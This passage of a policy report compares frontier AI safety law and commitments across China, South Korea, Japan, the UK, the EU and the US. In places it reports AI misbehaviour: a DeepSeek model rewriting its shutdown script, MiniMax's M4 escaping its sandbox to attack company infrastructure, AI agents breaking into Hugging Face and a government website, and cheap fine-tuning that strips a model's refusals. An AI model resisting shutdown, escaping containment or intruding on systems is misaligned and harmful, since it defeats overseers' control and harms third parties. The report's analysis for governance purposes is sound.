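- Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
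- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. These include questions on China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

The questions cover 31 risks, which Zhang and colleagues group under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. Averages like these are a good measure for frequent, fairly minor harms but a poor one for rare, disastrous harms. If ten out of 300 questions that the model should refuse were requests for help with a pathogen, the model could answer all ten, refuse the other 290 and still score 97%.

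The start-up then sends its provincial CAC office a form, its self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the file and tests the model, then passes the case to the national CAC for a second review. A successful service gets a filing number, which it must display. In Beijing the process takes two months on average, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

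The Interim Measures set no deadline for the decision and no special procedure for appealing it. A company that fails has to fix the problem and try again. The CAC's public lists include only the successes, so it is hard to judge how often companies fail. MLex counted 748 filed services and 435 registered applications by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 services and 46 applications for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert's entry for March and April adds 72 services and 49 applications, for a total of 868 services and 530 applications by the end of April 2026.

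### After launch

Under the Interim Measures, officials can still inspect a service after the provider has filed, and can require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for example, by further training), and report it to the authorities.

The penalties come mostly from other laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches, which is close to California's maximum of $1 million. Where no other law sets a penalty, the regulator can warn the provider and order corrections. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend the service, which is a much greater threat than a fine to a company that gets its revenue from one chatbot.

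The CAC uses these powers, mostly to regulate content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports sanctions against the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated material. People harmed by a model can also sue, but *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) finds that a recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court requires them to show that the provider of a software-based service was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous.

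### Which documents bind

China publishes so many documents on AI safety that outsiders easily mistake guidance for law. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, for example, is not mandatory, although Mills treats it as if it were. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of the binding rules from the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), covers rules from the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms to the 2026 measures on humanlike services.

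| Document | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Content, training data, assessment and filing |
| Labelling rules, in force since September 2025 | Binding | Marking AI-generated material |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Binding | Network security, with a general clause on AI |
| Measures on humanlike services, 2026 | Binding | Emotional companions and the protection of minors |
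| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | The 31 risks that companies test for |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | All AI risks, including cyberattack and loss of control |
| Emergency response guide, September 2025 | Guidance | Ten categories of security incident |
| Industry commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary | Safety tests before and after release |

The Cybersecurity Law's new clause on AI mentions risk monitoring and security oversight but adds no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The rules on humanlike services do impose requirements, though not on catastrophic risk. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14, according to the newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

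### Is it only about content?

Commentators usually say that China controls AI more tightly than the West before release, but is concerned with speech rather than disasters. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes a version of this claim, stating that China classifies risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse.

The first half is right for public services, because neither the EU nor any of the three US states requires routine official review before release.

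The 2024 document asked companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it included no tests for these risks. AI Safety in China found that the final national standards of 2025 still concentrated on current harms. The filing tests would therefore fail a harmless chatbot that discussed banned political subjects but could pass one with real skill at hacking.

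Chinese guidance now covers much more than speech. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing official concern about the abuse of open models and loss of control in the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 issued the third version on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that models which improve themselves might develop beyond human prediction and control. An appendix deals with the risks of AI agents. But the same document calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (in translation).

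Whether any of this becomes binding is the open question. Several 2026 initiatives point different ways:

- In July, the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes its concerns as data leaks and hallucinations, which wouldn't change the contrast much.
- In September, the AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.
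- In November, officials announced plans for standards covering AI from development to deployment, as well as legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, gives no timetable but links the plan to fears that AI could escape human control.

The CAC could enforce those standards by making them part of the filing review, because it can already refuse a service. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risk and oblige frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), to which Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei staff contributed, also calls for dangerous-capability tests before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

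### Internal models and open weights

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory in Beijing could run its best model internally without filing anything under them, whereas a large developer in California would have to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Some ethics rules do cover research, including, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that threaten safety or health. A general-purpose model that a developer uses to write its own code would not obviously fit that description.

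The Measures cover services and don't mention model weights, so uploading open weights for others to download probably isn't a "service" in itself. A Chinese company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot must file as the provider, and under the 2024 document, companies building on another firm's model are to choose one that has already been filed. An American company that runs the same weights in Ohio doesn't have to satisfy any Chinese regulator. Article 20 applies only to foreign services offered in China, and lets the CAC arrange for non-compliant ones to be blocked there.

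Downloaded model weights also lack the filters that a provider adds to its own service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a Concordia AI test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's guardrails and 40% without them. A review of the hosted chatbot would have shown the lower rate.

In July, policy analysts already expected Beijing to reconsider open weights (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). The most concrete step so far is a draft export control list from October, which covers 23 AI technologies. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*). If the final rules treated publishing weights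 as an export, the developer of a strong coding model might need permission to upload it. Concordia AI doesn't expect the controls to end open releases. The controls would still be a binding Chinese limit on a dangerous capability, though an odd one, because they wouldn't stop a company from offering the same capability within China.

### What companies have promised

China relies on voluntary frameworks for severe risks. Zhang and colleagues describe two main ones. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised to test models before release, and five more signed an updated version of the pledge in July 2025. That month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for developers. It sets "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which can stop further development or release.

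Chinese developers have been slow to publish what they promised. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia survey in which three of thirteen had published risk evaluation results.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026 with a policy that treats hosted services and open weights as separate releases. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company will test every model it plans to open without the service's guardrails, for cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are nearly the same four risks as in the EU's Code, so DeepSeek may have had European regulators partly in mind. It then assigns a tier for each risk:

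| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Extra analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

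The weak point is L1, because its limit rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger open model. A capability that needs the committee's approval this year may need only an ordinary assessment next year. The committee has at least seven members, who come from DeepSeek's management and teams, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need.

Other companies have already delayed or restricted releases. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which it then released in October. A Concordia researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed this was the first such delay that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified on safety grounds. MiniMax restricted some capabilities of its M4 model and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen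 security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026). These decisions are evidence of restraint, but China has no equivalent of SB 53's rule that a developer must follow its own framework, so DeepSeek could drop its policy at any time without breaking any AI law.

### If something goes wrong

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's emergency response guide covers AI incidents in more detail. It sorts them into four levels of severity, takes providers through prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The guide isn't binding, since Morrison Foerster notes that the committee's practice guides are implementation guidance. AI Safety in China found that the guide barely mentions frontier risks.

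The hard deadlines for reporting incidents are in general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025. An ordinary network operator must report a serious incident to the provincial CAC within four hours. For critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the limit is one hour. The operator must then file a full report within 30 days of the end of its response. An incident is serious enough if, for instance, it causes direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or exposes the personal data of a million people. California's SB 53 sets a much higher financial threshold, $1 billion, and allows 15 days for the initial report.

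However, the duty falls on the operator whose network suffers the incident. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim would have to report a serious breach. The developer's duty to report would be clear only if its own systems had suffered one. The rules also don't require reports of near misses. Ma reports that MiniMax's M4 showed in tests and training that it could escape its sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. The four-hour rule wouldn't have applied unless that caused serious damage, and outsiders know about it because MiniMax chose to disclose it.

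## South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and voluntary international commitments

South Korea has a national law with safety duties for the most powerful models, but when the law took effect, the government believed it covered no existing model. Japan's law has no penalties, and the United Kingdom tests models under agreements that companies can refuse to sign. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made promises that no court can enforce. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois later put much of the content of those promises into binding law.

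### South Korea's three conditions

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it supports the AI industry or regulates uses such as hiring and lending. Article 32 contains the duties for frontier models. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide from a Seoul law firm, the article and its decree apply only to AI that meets all of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10^26 operations in total.
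- It uses cutting-edge AI technology.
- It is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. Effects on life and physical safety count too, as 김 (2026) explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로*, an article for ZDNet Korea.

A company with such a model must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. It must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT. But Article 32 doesn't require the company to publish anything, so an outside group couldn't compare a company's promises with its conduct, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI in California.

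The decree applies to foreign developers if their conduct abroad affects the Korean market, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A company with no Korean office must appoint a local representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or more than a million Korean users a day. The representative's duties include submitting the safety results.

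Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called these frontier duties a world first. That claim is hard to defend, since the EU's duties had applied for five months by then and California's for three weeks.

In January the government also believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the conditions. Outside estimates had already put a few models above the 10^26 compute threshold by mid-2025, and those models plainly used cutting-edge technology, so the government probably thought they failed the condition on widespread effects.

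That condition is circular, because a company has to assess its model's risks only if the model is likely to have serious and widespread effects, which the company can hardly know before assessing the risks. The government's view is also out of date. Anthropic released Mythos to selected partners in April, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A ministry that examined either company's models today would struggle to conclude that they posed no widespread danger to people's safety or rights.

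### Small fines and a grace period

A company that breaches Article 32 can be fined at most 30 million won (about $20,300), and only if it ignores a ministry order to correct the breach. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns that much in about half a minute. Compliance therefore depends on companies wanting to avoid an open dispute with the government of a country where they sell.

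The ministry is also holding off on investigations and fines for at least the first year. Shin & Kim note an exception for very serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations, and Jie reports that the ministry may extend the period. But the lawyer Lee Keun-woo stresses in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) that the government has postponed only the penalties, so the duties already apply. The column is about AI used for decisions such as hiring, but the same reasoning applies to Article 32, so if any model meets the conditions, its developer must already give the ministry its results.

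### The draft rules on incidents and modified models

Article 32 leaves the practical details to a ministerial notice. Under the August 2026 draft, a company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it. The company would then have 7 days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days from the same report to explain the cause, the damage and its plans to prevent a repeat.

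Under the draft, an incident occurs when a fault in the AI, or something similar, actually harms someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or seriously harms public safety. The Korean constitution protects privacy and property as fundamental rights, so the theft of private data from Hugging Face would have had a fair chance of qualifying. California, however, decided that its own law didn't require a report.

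BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that companies might have to report errors as minor as an inaccurate answer. It wants the ministry to limit reports to harms such as death, serious injury or heavy property damage. BSA is right that the draft is too vague, but its proposed threshold would recreate the gap in California's law, which did not cover the break-in involving OpenAI.

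BSA's criticism of the rules on modified models is stronger. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another company fine-tunes it with 6 × 10^24 more, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the other conditions hold and the change counts as "substantial", which the draft doesn't define, the second company takes on every duty under Article 32. It would have to assess risks from training data it has never seen, while the original developer would have no duties under that article. The EU's one-third rule for modified models avoids this result.

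The compute threshold may not last. A working group that the ministry set up in March 2026 is reviewing the act, and BSA expects it to consider whether compute is still the right test. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the government designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, much as the European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold. The amendments already in effect are unrelated to frontier risk. Those of 21 July cover public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable groups, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

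### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no compute threshold and no separate category for frontier models. Businesses that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures, but the act doesn't specify what developers must test or document.

The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then give the companies involved guidance and advice. It can't fine a company under the act or order a model off the market. While the bill was before parliament, ministers said they could publish the names of companies in particularly bad cases, though the act doesn't mention this. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X for improvements after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people, and the responsible minister warned of legal measures if X did too little.

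Bad publicity is a serious threat to a Japanese bank or electronics maker that depends on its reputation at home. It is a much weaker threat to a foreign developer with few Japanese customers, or to one whose model is so good that customers will stay anyway. Other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, carry penalties, but they weren't written to make developers test for catastrophic risk.

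Japan also has an AI Safety Institute (AISI), whose *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) describes work on evaluation methods, guides, technical standards and international cooperation. Developers can use such guides to prepare for stricter regimes elsewhere.

### The United Kingdom's tests by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards. Developers give it access to their models by agreement. It has no statutory power to demand access, delay a release or fine a company, so if it finds a serious weakness, the developer decides what to do about it.

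Developers have reasons to cooperate with the institute. It employs specialists in fields such as cyberattack and biology, and as part of the government it can draw on security knowledge that a private evaluator may lack. Testing also lets a company learn of weaknesses before its customers do. These incentives fail when the company is in a hurry, because it can lawfully give the institute only a few days with the model, or no access.

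Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In December 2026 the government ruled out a separate AI law, according to an article in the Korean outlet AI Post (진, 2026, *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英*). The argument against a law is that its only effect would probably be to lose Britain access to the most advanced AI.

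That worry has some basis, since Britain is a much smaller market than the EU. But the leading developers already prepare safety frameworks for California and the EU's AI Office, and they still sell in both markets. A British law requiring the same documents would add little to their costs. Forcing them to hand over models before release would be a bigger risk, and it might also damage the goodwill that the institute now depends on for access.

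### India, Singapore, Canada and Brazil

Many governments have institutions for AI safety but few ways of learning what goes wrong. Qiao and colleagues assessed the readiness of 24 countries, using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

India has no general AI statute. The government's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. Binding rules that took effect in February 2026 require online platforms to label AI-generated material, but they don't address catastrophic risk.

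Singapore also relies on voluntary guidance. It published a governance framework for generative AI in 2024 and another for AI agents in January 2026. The agent framework advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to keep named people accountable for the agent.

Canada came closer to passing a statute, but its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. Its 2023 voluntary code for generative AI remained in place.

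Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text sorts AI systems by risk and allows fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover per breach, but the Senate's vote alone doesn't make it binding on developers.

### The Seoul commitments and their record

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Twenty companies have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits.

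CSIS ranks the commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared and notes that they do not protect whistleblowers. However, their most demanding promise is to hold back a dangerous model, which none of the three American state laws requires.

Compliance has been uneven. The frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 came from at most twelve of the twenty signatories, and they were often vague about how much risk is acceptable, the main thing the signatories had promised to define.

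The most public dispute over the commitments concerned Google, which made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google maintained that it was keeping them, and the dispute went unresolved because the commitments do not designate anyone to decide whether a company has complied.

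### The G7 framework and the Council of Europe convention

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, in talks named after Hiroshima. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they apply it by answering a standard questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The questions cover subjects including risk assessment, security, transparency and governance. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't check whether they are true.

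The OECD's review of the first twenty reports found that companies used a wide range of methods to test for risks, and that tools for tracing AI-generated content were still uncommon outside some large technology firms. The reports show what companies say they do, and the common questionnaire makes it easier for readers to notice when a company gives little detail. But readers can't tell from the answers whether a company skipped a test it claims to have run.

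The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan are among the signatories. A state takes on the treaty's main duties only by ratifying it. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, before it enters into force.

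The convention requires states to ensure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to have measures for identifying and reducing risks. A state can apply these duties directly to private companies or deal with companies in another suitable way. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. A developer's obligations therefore depend on the national law that implements the convention.

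| | Is it law? | Is the duty specific? | Does an outsider check? | What does a breach cost? | Who can easily withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 32 | Yes | Clear compute threshold, vague other conditions | Ministry receives the results | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order | No company; parliament can amend the act |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Yes | No | Government can look into harmful cases | Bad publicity | No company; parliament can amend the act |
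| UK testing | No | Depends on each agreement | AI Security Institute | No set penalty | Probably either side |
| Seoul commitments | No | Companies set their own limits | Only unofficial trackers | Criticism | Any signatory |
| G7 reporting framework | No | Standard questions | OECD publishes answers without verifying them | Criticism | Any participant |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | Broad principles | Other member states review reports | No fine | A state, by giving notice |

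### How the Seoul promises became law

SB 53 requires large developers in California to adopt the kind of framework promised in Seoul, and New York and Illinois followed with similar requirements. CSIS finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have the same core requirements: publishing a framework, assessing risks and reducing them.

California can penalize a large developer that ignores its framework, whereas a company that signed the Seoul commitments risks only criticism for doing so. California's law also requires companies that did not sign the commitments to publish a framework if they meet its criteria.

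The state laws left out the promise to hold back a dangerous model, and the EU's Code of Practice applies it only to signatories. South Korea hosted the summit, but Article 32 of its law doesn't even require companies to publish a framework.

Australia's move towards legislation began after an AI agent broke into a government website. In September 2026 the government disclosed that OpenAI had told it of the break-in, and it judged the information it had received inadequate. In November it announced plans for a law with independent evaluations, mandatory incident reports and a dedicated regulator, 김 reports. The law would apply to frontier companies that want to do business in Australia, but the government has yet to decide the exact thresholds and the start date.

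## What binds deployers, investors and insurers

A company that builds on someone else's frontier model has almost no duties under the rules for frontier developers. In the EU, its main duties come from a separate part of the AI Act on high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and most of those duties start on 2 December 2027. In the United States, its position depends mostly on its contract with the developer and on older laws for its industry. Investors and insurers have no duties as such under any frontier law. The law affects them through what a company must tell its shareholders and what it must pay when its model causes harm.

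### What the developer must pass on

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the product built around it. A credit-scoring tool is a system, and the language model inside it may come from another company. Article 53 requires a model's developer to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters, the tools needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

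Developers send the results of their tests for severe risks to the AI Office, but the annex doesn't require them to share those results with companies that build on their models. A hospital group that builds on a model may therefore know how long a document the model can read, but not how often testers got past its safeguards. A company that only subscribes to a finished chatbot has no right to the documentation, because Article 53 gives that right only to companies that build systems. Companies that build on a free, open model usually have no right to it either, unless the model poses systemic risk.

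According to 高, a company that gets too little can complain to the AI Office through a channel that also covers copyright and cybersecurity.

### Two ways to become a provider

A company that modifies a model takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original, which few will do. A company can much more easily become the provider of a high-risk system, by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer can change a general chatbot's purpose in this way with a paragraph of instructions for ranking job applicants.

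The chatbot's original supplier must then cooperate and hand over technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If a single line in the supplier's terms rules them out, the employer can have all the duties of a provider but little of the information it needs to meet them.

### High-risk uses and their new dates

The uses that count as high-risk include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act also lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so some insurers are themselves deployers of high-risk systems. A deployer must:

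- follow the provider's instructions
- assign trained people who have the authority to overrule the system
- check that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and stop using it if it endangers health, safety or rights
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them
- report serious incidents to the provider first and then to the authorities

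These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to launch systems before that date and avoid significant design changes later.

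Some lighter duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to label deepfakes and tell people when AI is reading their emotions. 高 gives the example of a shop whose cameras analyse customers' faces to choose which adverts to show them.

National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their single point of contact.

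### A European bank with an American model

Suppose a bank in Dublin wants to use an American developer's model to score applications for personal loans. It reaches the model through an API, writes the instructions, adds its own data and plans to launch on 1 March 2028. Because the bank both builds and uses the tool, it has the duties in the last two columns below. If it bought a finished tool from a software company, that company would have the duties in the middle column.

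| | Developer of the model | Builder of the credit tool | User of the credit tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Systemic risks of the model | Risks of the tool, and whether it meets the Act's requirements | Effects on applicants' fundamental rights |
| Document | Files for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model | Technical file, instructions and an entry in the EU's database | Logs, and results of the rights assessment |
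| Monitor | Incidents and misuse after release | The tool's performance for as long as it is in use | Daily operation, through staff who can overrule it |
| Report | Serious incidents to the AI Office | Serious incidents to the national authority | Serious incidents to the builder, then the authority |
| From | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

Most private deployers don't have to assess effects on fundamental rights, but banks that score consumers do. The assessment covers who the tool will affect, how it might harm them and what the bank will do if harm occurs. The Commission has published a draft template and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Uuk reports that once the template is final, deployers must use it and notify the authority of the results.

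Now suppose the developer updates its model in June 2028. The bank compares men and women with the same incomes and repayment records, and finds that the tool refuses 30% of the women and 20% of the men. With 50 applicants of each sex, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four. With 400 of each, it would appear by chance about one time in a thousand. A small bank that checks only one month's figures could easily miss the problem.

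EU law forbids sex discrimination in access to services, so the bank is probably dealing with a serious incident. Once it has established that the tool probably caused the incident, it must report it within 15 days of learning of it. But the Act doesn't expressly oblige the bank to tell the model's developer, which may be the only company able to find the cause, so the bank needs a contract that covers notifying the developer.

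The bank has other duties long before December 2027. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. The EU's revised consumer credit rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, let an applicant ask for an explanation and a human review. Since January 2025, banks have also had to manage the risk of relying on technology suppliers. In June 2026, the US export directive took Anthropic's Fable offline for 18 days. A European bank with a credit tool built on Fable would have needed another model or enough loan officers to assess applications themselves.

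### What the American laws leave to contract

California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois give the bank no rights against the developer. The bank can read the developer's published safety framework and release reports, including any restrictions on use. It can't demand the unredacted versions or a warning after an incident, or sue under these laws if the developer breaks its framework.

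A careful customer negotiates for notice before the developer changes or withdraws a model, prompt reports of incidents, access to logs, and a shared cost of any failure. Large banks may get these terms, but small companies usually have to accept the developer's standard contract, which commonly limits damages to about a year's fees. A company that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model might recover only $200,000.

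Other American laws still bind deployers according to what they do. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever software it used.

### Chinese models in American products

A company that downloads an open model may have no contract with the model's developer. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese models this way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

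Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a model from China's Moonshot AI, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families beyond a trivial scale. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 pages of the 50-page House report, found no allegation in those pages that any of the three companies had broken the law.

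*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would also cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers. The chairs also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Without one, a contractor could unknowingly break the ban by buying an American coding tool that contains a Chinese model.

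These recommendations bind nobody. A narrower limit is already in force. The Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' IT systems in October, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A pending bill would extend that ban to every model from a foreign adversary. Like other pending bills, it lapses in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will control both chambers from then.

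The case for a ban is strongest where a model's origin is hidden, as it was with Composer 2. It is weaker on leaks of customer data, because the committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces that risk. DoorDash's evidence does not fit well with the chairs' comparison of the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. The company estimated that it could drop most of the models almost immediately, though replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months.

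The report's most alarming finding, on hacking, is that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a new model by the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A federal procurement ban would not stop criminals from downloading the model.

### What a developer must tell investors

No frontier AI law specifies what an investor must check before funding a developer, or makes an ordinary shareholder responsible for what a model does. A controlling owner's revenue can make a developer "large" under the state laws, but the duties still fall on the developer.

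Securities law does more. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing the material risks. If the statement is materially false or leaves out something important, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $80, and the price falls to $60 when investors learn that it had concealed a failed safety test. Their claims could reach

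100 million × ($80 − $60) = $2 billion

minus any part of the fall that the company can show had another cause. That is 2,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, shows how much a developer will disclose under that pressure. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. They run to about 69,800 words, compared with the 15,600 that Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts in Meta's. Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also acknowledges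 that its models might develop faster than it can put adequate safety measures in place.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. That is fair, but the law requires little beyond the risks to investors. A prospectus covers a safety failure because it could hurt the business through "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down even the danger it mentions. He also reads the filing as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan, which makes one of the largest risks hard to separate from what investors are paying for.

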